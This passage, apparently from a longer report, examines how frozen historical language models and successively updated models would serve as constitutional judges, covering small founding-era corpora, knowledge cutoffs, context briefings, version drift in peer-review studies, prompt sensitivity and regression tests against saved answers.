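A model of 1787 would have far less to learn from than talkie had. The founding-era corpus contains about 136 million words. At 1.3 tokens per word, a typical figure for English, that is about 177 million tokens. A rough rule from 2022 recommends 20 tokens of training text for each weight, so the corpus supports a model with

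177 million / 20 ≈ 9 million weights

TypewriterLM is about 800 times larger. This is also slightly generous, since the corpus runs to 1799 and a strict cutoff would exclude the later texts. The table compares it with four existing historical models, using figures for Mr. Chatterbox from Willison and for GPT-1905 from the page for *GPT-1905*:

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Tokens of text | Tokens per weight |
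|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 340 million | 2.93 billion | 8.6 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 billion | 40 billion | 12.2 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 7.5 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |
| Founding-era corpus only | 1799 | 9 million | 177 million | 20 |

The rule describes how to make the best use of a given amount of computing, so builders can exceed it by training on the same text several times, as TypewriterLM's builders did. Repetition helps less than new text, however. *Claudius Purus 110M*, which has 110 million weights, made sixteen passes through texts from before the common era. It writes in a good period style but has almost no knowledge of the world. Mr. Chatterbox, trained on far more text, recalled only one of the 492 earlier events in Luo and colleagues' test.

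A larger source is Eighteenth Century Collections Online, a commercial archive with more than 30 million scanned pages from books printed mostly in Britain. At 200 words a page, that is about 8 billion tokens, enough to train a model with about 400 million weights. That is far more than 9 million but still small, and the model would learn mainly British English from poor scans.

Builders can also get more text by covering a longer period, but the model then learns the language of several periods at once. Breen asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860, seventy years before its cutoff. On another occasion, it named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his probable successor. When Luo and colleagues gave TypewriterLM words whose meanings had changed during industrialization, it could produce both the older and the newer senses. A model of 1787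 English trained on text from the whole preceding century would likewise mix in senses that had died out by 1787.

Larger historical models will probably not solve this. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But little of the additional text would date from before 1787, and no more text from that period can be written. The group hoped to release a larger model in the summer of 2026, but the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie was still the largest historical model in *Chronologic* that September.

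### Whose English the model would learn

A historical model learns the English of people whose writing reached print and then survived. Breen asked 70 copies of talkie about their age, work and home. The answers described mostly men, surprisingly often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "Gentleman". Underwood and colleagues likewise say their benchmark can't show whether a model represents a random sample of people on the street in 1850.

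The problem would be worse for the founding era, because six founders wrote almost 30% of the words in its main corpus. A model could reproduce the English of Jefferson's letters well and still misrepresent how a farmer in New Hampshire understood "excise". Builders can partly correct this by adding texts by other writers, as Underwood and colleagues did with books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay and Tokyo. But each added text is a tiny share of the training data unless the builders repeat it.

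The model would also learn its sources' prejudices along with their language. *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, reports that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical distortions in talkie. Its headline calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. An interpreter of the original Constitution has to know that "other Persons" in the three-fifths clause meant enslaved people, but it doesn't have to share the framers' opinion of them. But removing the prejudice after pretraining would require examples or judges from a later period.

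## How a frozen model loses touch with the present

A frozen model gradually becomes outdated as new words, new senses of old words, new things and new facts appear. A model frozen in 1990 would lack the word *blog*. It would have the word *cloud*, but might misinterpret "storing photographs in the cloud" as a reference to the weather. It would have no information about phones that record their owners' locations, and it would give the wrong name for the current president.

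New words are the easiest of these to notice. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested models on recent Korean coinages. On average, commercial models could define 35% of the words that appeared before their knowledge cutoff and 11% of those that appeared later. Given one example sentence, they could define 31% of the later words, so users can partly make up for the gap by using a new word in context.

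New senses of old words are more dangerous than new words, because a frozen model may assume the meaning it already knows. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, invented a vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group, in which some terms were common words with new meanings and others were made up. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions about the redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. These meanings were private rather than recent, but a frozen model faces much the same problem when it meets an old word in a new sense.

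Models trained on historical texts tend to describe newer things as something familiar from those texts. The model in *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026), trained on texts from 1800 to 1875, described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". One of the pre-1918 Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, apparently interpreting the union as a dynastic one.

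Models also give no warning when their facts are out of date. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the 1930 model talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days when asked to describe the world of 2026. For an interpreter of law, an outdated rule is a more serious problem than a bad forecast. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. It relied on outdated American standards, missed a stricter European limit from 2024, and did not mention that the rules might have changed.

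### Surprise in bits per byte

Researchers can measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. If a text is B bytes long (in plain English, a byte is one character), its surprise in bits per byte is

−(1/B) Σ log₂ P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

"The war ends in 1945" is 20 bytes long. If a model gives the whole phrase a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, the surprise is 20 bits, which is 1 bit per byte. A model that gives it 1 in 2³⁰, about one in a billion, scores 1.5 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split the text into different tokens.

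Levine and colleagues calculated this for talkie on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, with these averages:

| Model | Cutoff | Bits per byte before the cutoff | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
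| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |

For talkie, the difference makes a typical 100-byte description of a later event about 100 trillion times less probable than one of an earlier event. The later events were not simply harder to predict, because the curve for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly flat over the three centuries. (Only 38 of the events came after its own cutoff, too few to say much about its decay.)

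The historical models' curves began to rise shortly before their cutoffs, probably because people had not yet written much about the most recent events. *LibEvoBench* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from software libraries, which programmers revise often. Models' scores on the parts of a library that kept changing fell by 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on the stable parts stayed flat. A frozen interpreter should likewise remain reliable about whatever has stayed the same.

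The model can keep falling behind even where talkie's curve is flat, because a sentence made of ordinary words can describe something absent from the training data. In the Polish tests, the largest model averaged 3.95 bits per byte on words from after 1918 and 0.89 on period words. It scored 8.17 on *NKWD*, the Soviet secret police, but only 0.73 on the Polish for "second world war", because each word in that phrase was common in 1900. A low score therefore does not prove that a model can interpret a new expression.

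Age explains only part of a historical model's weakness. Questions that made no sense in 1930 account for only about half of the knowledge gap between talkie and its web-trained twin. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. A model frozen today wouldn't have the scanning problem, so it would probably do better at first than talkie's results suggest.

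### Where a model's knowledge ends

This decay also affects ordinary models within a few years. According to *Wieszcz-XIX*, Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger does not solve the problem.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline month by month with 9,000 questions about financial events from January 2023 to September 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall for events of October 2025 and reached its low level for those of June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of companies' quarterly earnings from before its decline and 31% from after it. When the models forecast earnings from financial reports supplied with the question, they showed no significant loss compared with an older model, so the decline apparently affected their memory of events but not their ability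 to use the documents.

Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, but it may not be where useful knowledge ends:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Finance (Li and colleagues) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Finance (Li and colleagues) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | News (Pęzik and colleagues) |
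| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | October 2023 | News (Pęzik and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Prices and interest rates (Qian, Wang and colleagues) |

The methods differ, since Li and colleagues date the end of the decline and the others look for a sharp drop or a midpoint. But the two results for Llama 3.3 are more than two years apart, which suggests a model has different cutoffs for different kinds of fact. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops on the news questions, in early 2023 and late 2024. The form of the question matters too. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline on questions that a language model had written from research papers, but a clear decline on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers.

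Users can't reliably find out where a model's knowledge ends by asking it. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Llama 3.3 kept claiming to know economic figures for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5 instead understated its knowledge, answering 76% of questions correctly but claiming to know only 38% of the facts.

A frozen model may also treat the time of its training cutoff as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers a model's current year from the verb tenses it associates with different years. For nine of eleven models, the inferred year was within a year of the training cutoff. So a briefing should at least begin with today's date.

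### Briefing the model on the present

The obvious remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and describe the present in the model's context window, the text it can process along with a question. The model keeps its original language and receives information about telephones only when a case involves one.

Levine and colleagues tried an extreme version of this with talkie. They showed it several programs in Python, which first appeared in 1991, and asked it to write new ones, giving it 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few, and every correct answer was a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is impressive for a model with no knowledge of computers, but a judge would need to understand much more to follow a dispute about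 software.

Current models are much better at using what they are given. Wu and Xiao found that when a prompt stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra followed it 99.8% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, 63%. Mastering a whole unfamiliar system is harder. *CL-bench* (2026) tested whether models could learn new knowledge from long documents and apply it, and the best model in February 2026, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Several stronger models have come out since, so that figure is probably out of date. A community that froze a current model would find it far easier to brief than a small historical model of 1787.

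Models do not always follow a briefing that contradicts their training. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models were more likely to answer from memory, but the phrasing of the question alone could change how often a model did so by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the answer in the passage.

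Cautious wording can also make a model less likely to use a new meaning. In the translation tests of *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models used a supplied meaning 75% of the time when the prompt said what a word "means", but only 57% when it said what the word "may mean". If someone honestly describes a new usage as uncertain, the model may fall back on the old one.

A frozen judge may also make the opposite mistake and accept the briefing too easily. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models documents that contradicted answers the models had already got right. In multiple-choice tests the models usually adopted the document's wrong answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. A frozen judge has even less protection, because it has no later knowledge to compare with a claim about the present. A false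 briefing may therefore lead to a wrong ruling even if the judge reads the law correctly.

### Restarting a stored judge

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes a way to limit how much new information can change an AI judge. An institution stores an AI system that understands the institution's founding goals and starts it afresh whenever an unclear case comes up. The system receives the information it needs for that case, gives its decision, and carries nothing over to the next one, so its values cannot drift over years of experience.

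Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see that the information a model needs for a case could still cause trouble, because there may be many ways to summarize a complex situation and different summaries could lead to different judgments. For important decisions, they would therefore start many copies of the model and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies would compare their conclusions and could also advise on how to brief further copies. If the answer depended on something that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments, the institution would treat this as a sign of drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this process could remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all of it.

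Comparing copies works well against random mistakes. If each summary has a 20% chance of leading its copy to the wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that a majority of nine copies is wrong is only about 2%.

But the copies share the same weights, so they will tend to misread the same words. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash each question ten more times and took a majority vote. For common words with new meanings, 65% of the original errors remained after the vote. Even a different model may not help much, since DeepSeek made 78% of the errors GPT-6 Astra made, compared with the 29% expected by chance. These tests repeated the same question without changing the description, so varied summaries might do better. But adding copies won't reveal the problem if every summary uses a word whose meaning has changed.

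The person writing the summary has to realize that a word needs a definition and supply it, because the model is little help. When Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek to explain the terms from its own knowledge first, its accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%. Giving it the true definitions raised its accuracy to 97%.

### Explaining a data search to a reader from 1787

Suppose a court uses a model with the language and knowledge of 1787 as a judge and asks it about a case like *Chatrie*, in which the police had Google identify phones near a robbery. The court's clerk has to include the text of the Fourth Amendment, because Congress didn't propose it until 1789. The clerk might then write, "The police obtained location data from Google for phones within 150 meters of a bank."

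*Google* and *phones* are new words, so the clerk will probably think to explain them. *Police* is riskier because in 1787 it usually meant the government and regulation of a community, not a force of officers. *Data* meant facts taken as given in an argument. *Meter* was a term for rhythm in poetry, and the French had not yet created the unit of length.

The clerk can avoid these words, but still has to choose what to tell the judge. Here are two possible summaries:

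*A company keeps, with each customer's permission, a journal of the places the customer visits. An officer with a warrant asked the company which customers had been near a bank when it was robbed.*

*Nearly everyone carries a small instrument that can record where its owner goes, day and night. A company holds the record, but the owner may correct or destroy it. Officers who suspected nobody in particular made the company go through these records to find out who had been near a bank.*

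Both summaries are accurate, and a reader from 1787 could understand either. The first sounds like asking a merchant about his account books, much as Justice Alito compared Google to a travel agency. The second is closer to a general warrant, which let officers search without naming a suspect and which many Americans of the founding era hated. "Asked" makes the officers' action sound less like a search than "go through" does, and if the clerk had called it a "data search", he would have answered the question before the court.

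Suppose the clerk divides these summaries among ten copies of the judge, and those who read the first find no search while those who read the second find one. The majority's finding will depend on how many copies received each summary. The disagreement is still useful because it shows the court that the outcome depends on how it describes the facts. The copies could ask how many people carry such instruments, or whether customers understood what they had agreed to, but someone who lives in the present would have to answer, and would face the same choices of wording and emphasis.

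*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution whose copies cannot agree could choose an option that is imperfect but not catastrophic. A court has less freedom to do this, because if it declines to call the officers' action a search, the evidence remains admissible and the defendant may go to prison.

Restarting the judge also erases its memory of earlier rulings. The clerk can put them in the next briefing, but after a century there may be thousands of them, and someone has to select the relevant ones. If the clerk leaves out a relevant ruling, two defendants with nearly identical cases may get different results.

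Courts already partly address the problem of selection by letting each side present its own account. Each party could write a summary for the frozen judge, challenge the other's wording, and put the final text on the public record. This would make it harder for one clerk to control the outcome, but both sides could still overlook the same shift in meaning. To catch it, they would need help from someone who knew both modern English and the English of 1787. If that helper were a current language model, each new version might describe the same facts differently, and the judge's rulings could change as a result.

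## How updated models change their reading of the same words

An updated model may read an old clause differently from its predecessor because its training text includes newer senses of the words or new court rulings, or because its developers have changed how they train it. Such a change in judgment on the same input between model versions is called version drift.

Suppose a court asks two versions of a model whether ten years in prison for stealing a bicycle is "cruel". The later version might say yes because people have started using the word for milder treatment, or because its developers trained it to criticize more readily. Training can change much faster than language. Judges took about ten years to change how they used *expectation*, even with a Supreme Court ruling to prompt them, while Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026.

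### The same papers under successive versions

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) measured version drift in peer review. In November 2026, twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each model filled in the conference's form and rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as accepting the paper.

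Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly chosen papers, while Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. The earlier and later versions read the same papers under the same instructions, and neither later version accepted any paper the earlier one had rejected. Chance explains little of the drop, because when Guo reran each of the four models on about two dozen papers, each changed its verdict on between one and five.

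The later versions were also trained on newer text, so the test does not fully separate changes in English from changes in training methods. Training methods are the more likely explanation, because English changes little in a few months and the gap between the Opus versions was similar for papers first posted in different months.

Acceptance rates changed unevenly from version to version. On the smaller sample, five successive Opus versions accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of the papers, while 31% of human reviewers' ratings were on the accept side. OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29%. The Opus versions still differed when the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked for ratings to match. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

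To find where the two Opus versions diverged, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from their reviews of 79 papers. Each version then rated both sets of critiques without seeing the papers. This splits the gap of 51 points into three parts:

- Replacing the earlier version's critiques with the later version's lowered acceptance by 35 points, averaged over the two scorers.
- Opus 4.6 was much more generous in its full reviews than its own critiques suggested. It accepted 65% of the papers in those reviews but only 28% when it rated its critiques alone. For Opus 5.5 the figures were 14% and 7%. This accounts for another 30 points.
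- Given the same critique, Opus 5.5 was the more lenient scorer, which reduced the gap by 14 points. (When the scorers could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 became the harsher one.)

GPT-6.1 Sol, which had written neither set, also found a 35-point difference between the critiques. Harsher language explains only some of this difference, because 24 points remained after a rewrite that removed the evaluative wording and kept the technical objections. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and the Opus 4.6 critiques listed 12. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the papers and judged that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6, so most of the additional objections had some basis.

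An updated judge might similarly find more objections to a statute than its predecessor did, most of them reasonable, and strike down laws that its predecessor had upheld. This could happen even if the two versions agreed on what every word in the constitution meant.

### Shifted origin, changed order and lost resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a model that judges as a scoring function:

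s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here x is the thing to be judged, and z(x) lists its assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty. The weights w set how much each criterion counts, b raises or lowers every result by the same amount, and g converts the result into the final score. An update can change w, b or g.

For example, suppose proposal A scores 3 for soundness and 1 for novelty, while proposal B scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, A wins 4 to 3. If b falls by 1, A still wins, 3 to 2, which Zhang and Yang call a change of origin. If novelty counts three times as much as soundness, B wins 7 to 6, which is a change of order. If g becomes so flat that both proposals get a 4, the judge has lost resolution and can no longer tell them apart.

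They tested one version change in each of three families of open models, using 348 proposals for machine-learning research:

| Version change | Main failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Shifted origin | Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Changed order | The later version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Lost resolution | The later version gave 93% of proposals the same score |

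Newer versions are therefore not always stricter, so assuming that they are is not a reliable way to correct for an update in advance. A rise in the average score can also look like leniency and hide changes in ranking. Mistral's average rose, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. The later Mistral version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, but its final scores no longer did. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the problem did not appear when the same version judged code.

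To test whether the versions disagreed because one knew more about the subject, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and of Gemma the same sheets of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance, and sheets of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. However, another model had written the relevant sheets, and they covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified. Fuller evidence from experts might narrow the gap more, but a court shouldn't expect two versions to agree just because it has given them the same information.

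### Variation within one version

A difference between two versions of a model means little unless it exceeds the variation within each version. The wording of the question is one source of that variation. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 disputes over insurance contracts, such as whether a navigation device in a car is a car "accessory". They asked each question in nine ways. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes or no", and others asked whether the model agreed that the driver was *not* covered.

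Across 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute, the model answered all nine wordings consistently in only nine. Some of the wordings are hard for people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. But even after the researchers set aside the four most troublesome wordings, the models answered consistently in only 33% of cases. A lawyer could exploit this by trying different wordings until the model gave the desired answer.

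These models are now old. The strongest was GPT-4, which was consistent on at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the disputes. Newer models still have the problem in some form. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on moral dilemmas, with several reasoning settings for some of them. In every setting, the form of the question affected the answers. Some models were biased toward the word "yes" or "no", others toward whichever option came first, and a few toward approving whatever the question proposed.

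Huang also found a partial remedy, which was to let the models explain their decisions freely and have a second model record which side they had taken. The results mostly agreed with ratings on a graded scale. So a court would do better to ask an AI judge for a reasoned decision than a one-word answer, and to ask in several forms.

A model can answer the same prompt differently even when its reported version hasn't changed. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of answers to the same prompts, ten times each, through a cloud service. The temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was set to zero, and the service reported the same model version throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 still reversed 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and the highest reversal rate for any model was 9.7%.

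Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services run models, for example small rounding differences when a computer processes many users' requests together. The experiment did not test this explanation or prove that the weights stayed fixed. If the explanation is right, even a frozen model may sometimes give different answers to the same question. Such reversals are concentrated in close cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed about 5% of its verdicts overall and about 40% on items where its verdict changed at least once, but its overall ranking of the competing models hardly changed.

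### From research papers to rules

Guo's results concern reviews of research papers and proposals, which differ from constitutions. The review form does not define how good is good enough, so the reviewer has to decide, and a small change in training can shift that threshold a lot. A clause that sets a minimum age of thirty-five leaves a model much less room for interpretation. Guo's results are more relevant to words such as "cruel", "excessive" and "unreasonable", where a judge also has to set a threshold that the text does not specify.

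In one small example with legal rules, the invented spacecraft statute, most of Claude Opus 4.6's errors disappeared between March and April, although the model's name stayed the same. The answers improved, but someone who had relied on one from March might have lost a case in April.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* shows how much models can disagree about how to apply a written rule. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one on universal equality and fair treatment, this happened in more than 85% of the conversations.

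They measured the size of the disagreement by its entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of models that give the judgment y. With logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel of five scores 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

The researchers then tried to narrow the disagreement on the five most disputed rules by telling all the models to use the same method of interpretation. They tested twelve methods, which included reading the rule narrowly, reading it broadly in light of its purpose, and ten drawn from the canons of construction, the traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Disagreement on all five rules was at or near its highest when the models had no guidance. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's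 benefit.

The panel included two generations each of Qwen and Gemma, but the study measured disagreement across all five models, so it does not show how much a single update changes a model's reading. Given that disagreement, founders could take the precaution of writing the method of interpretation into the constitution, much as McGinnis and Rappaport would hold judges to the interpretive rules of the founding era. Successive versions would then be given the same method, though they could still apply the same canon differently.

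### Judge.AI and the promise not to change its mind

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a republic founded in 2030 in which human legislators write the statutes and a single language model, Judge.AI, applies them. Before acting, a citizen can describe a plan to Judge.AI and learn whether it is legal. The answer is binding, so the same model will rule the same way if the state later prosecutes. Textualism is the view that judges should apply a law's words rather than its makers' purposes, and Kieffaber argues that anyone who values it for its predictability should welcome this system.

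Kieffaber thinks it hardly matters how Judge.AI resolves a truly ambiguous phrase. It could flip a coin, as long as it tells people the result before they act and "doesn't change its mind" afterwards. Version drift, in which an updated model reads the same words differently, would break this condition. If a beekeeper gets approval for a hive in 2034 and the state replaces the model in 2035, the new version might find the same hive illegal in 2036.

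The state could solve the beekeeper's problem by honoring answers that earlier versions gave, but the law would still change for everyone who hadn't asked. Ordinary courts limit such changes by following precedent. Kieffaber's system would abolish precedent on the ground that a model that reads statutes correctly doesn't need it. Nothing would then require a new version to follow its predecessor's readings.

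Kieffaber would let the legislature amend a statute or "patch" Judge.AI if a majority dislikes a reading. Such a patch would have democratic approval, but an update that developers made to improve the model's speed or general ability could change its readings of dozens of old statutes without anyone having asked for those changes.

### Fifty small updates

Small changes between neighboring versions can add up to a large one, as small losses between generations of Vedic teachers would. If each update keeps 98% of the current readings and no changed reading ever reverts, 50 updates leave

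0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36% of the original readings. At one update every two years, that would take a century. The result is very sensitive to the share kept:

| Readings kept at each update | Left after 10 updates | Left after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |

The 98% is an assumption, and the true figure for a constitution could be higher or lower. For peer review it can be far lower. Opus 5.5 matched only 48% of Opus 4.6's verdicts on Guo's 183 papers, although several versions came between the two models.

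Some readings would also revert in practice. If every question has a yes-or-no answer and each update reverses a random 2% of the answers, some later reversals will restore the original answer. After 50 updates, the share that matches the original is (1 + 0.96⁵⁰)/2, or about 56%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin for every answer.

Both calculations are too pessimistic because they treat all questions as equally unstable. Suppose that a tenth of the questions are hard, and that each update changes a fifth of the readings on those and none of the others. Each update still keeps 98% of all readings, but about 90% of the original readings survive indefinitely. This stability helps courts less than the 90% figure suggests, because people rarely go to court over easy questions.

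### Checking against the original answers

Comparing each new version with the one it replaces is the obvious way to control version drift, but it can miss large cumulative changes. Suppose a state rejects any version that changes more than 2% of its predecessor's answers. Fifty versions in a row could pass this test and still leave only 36% of the original readings. Small errors accumulate in the same way when a carpenter cuts each board to match the last one, but not when every board is measured against the first.

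The state could instead save a set of questions with the original model's answers and require every later version to match at least 98% of those answers. This would limit the total drift on the saved questions, however many times the model is updated.

Evidence from essay grading suggests that detecting a change between model versions does not require a huge set of test texts. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models graded student essays, including Brazilian exam essays scored out of 1,000. All five version changes made grading harsher or more lenient, by as much as 133 points. Regrading 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and the smallest shift required about 100. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test runs before a new version judges anything important.

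A legal test would need more questions if drift affected only a few readings. The state would need about 150 questions to have a 95% chance of catching a change that affects 2% of readings, by the same calculation as for drafters' worked examples. It would also have to ask each question several times and in several wordings, because some judges in Ayyagari's study reversed more than 2% of their verdicts without any update.

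Some answers should change over time. Whether the police need a warrant for phone records may depend on last year's rulings, while whether "domestic Violence" in Article IV covers an assault within a family should always have the same answer. The saved questions therefore have to state all the relevant facts and rulings, so that a change in the answer comes from the model rather than from new facts or rulings.

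The questions also have to stay at least partly secret. If they end up in the training text of later models, those models may learn the expected answers without reading the clauses in the expected way. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first authors of many published papers from their titles alone. Opus 4.6 said it recognized 11 of the already decided papers and accepted all of them, though going by its record on similar papers, it would have accepted about five.

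If the original model still runs, the state can replace leaked questions by asking it new ones. Commercial providers may not keep it running. One provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle of the study. A state that relied on this check would need its own copy of the weights and machines to run them.

A new version can do well on the saved questions and still behave differently in ordinary cases. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, Zhang and Yang found that judgments became stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on their fixed test set but by 0.73 on the larger pool of proposals. The saved questions should include many close cases, because a version can agree with the original on every easy question and still decide most disputes differently.

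If a new version of a model fails, the right fix depends on what changed. A conference whose new model reviews too harshly can lower the passing score or accept the top 30% of papers. Guo found that two Opus versions agreed on about 83% of papers when each accepted its own top 30%, compared with 57% for their raw ratings. A court can't fix its model this way, because a punishment isn't cruel merely for being among the harshest 30%. The court would have to retrain the new version, keep the old one, or correct the disputed readings one by one.

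The original model may also have been wrong, in which case this check would preserve its mistakes. The people who wrote and adopted the text are still alive at the founding and can review the answers before anyone saves them.
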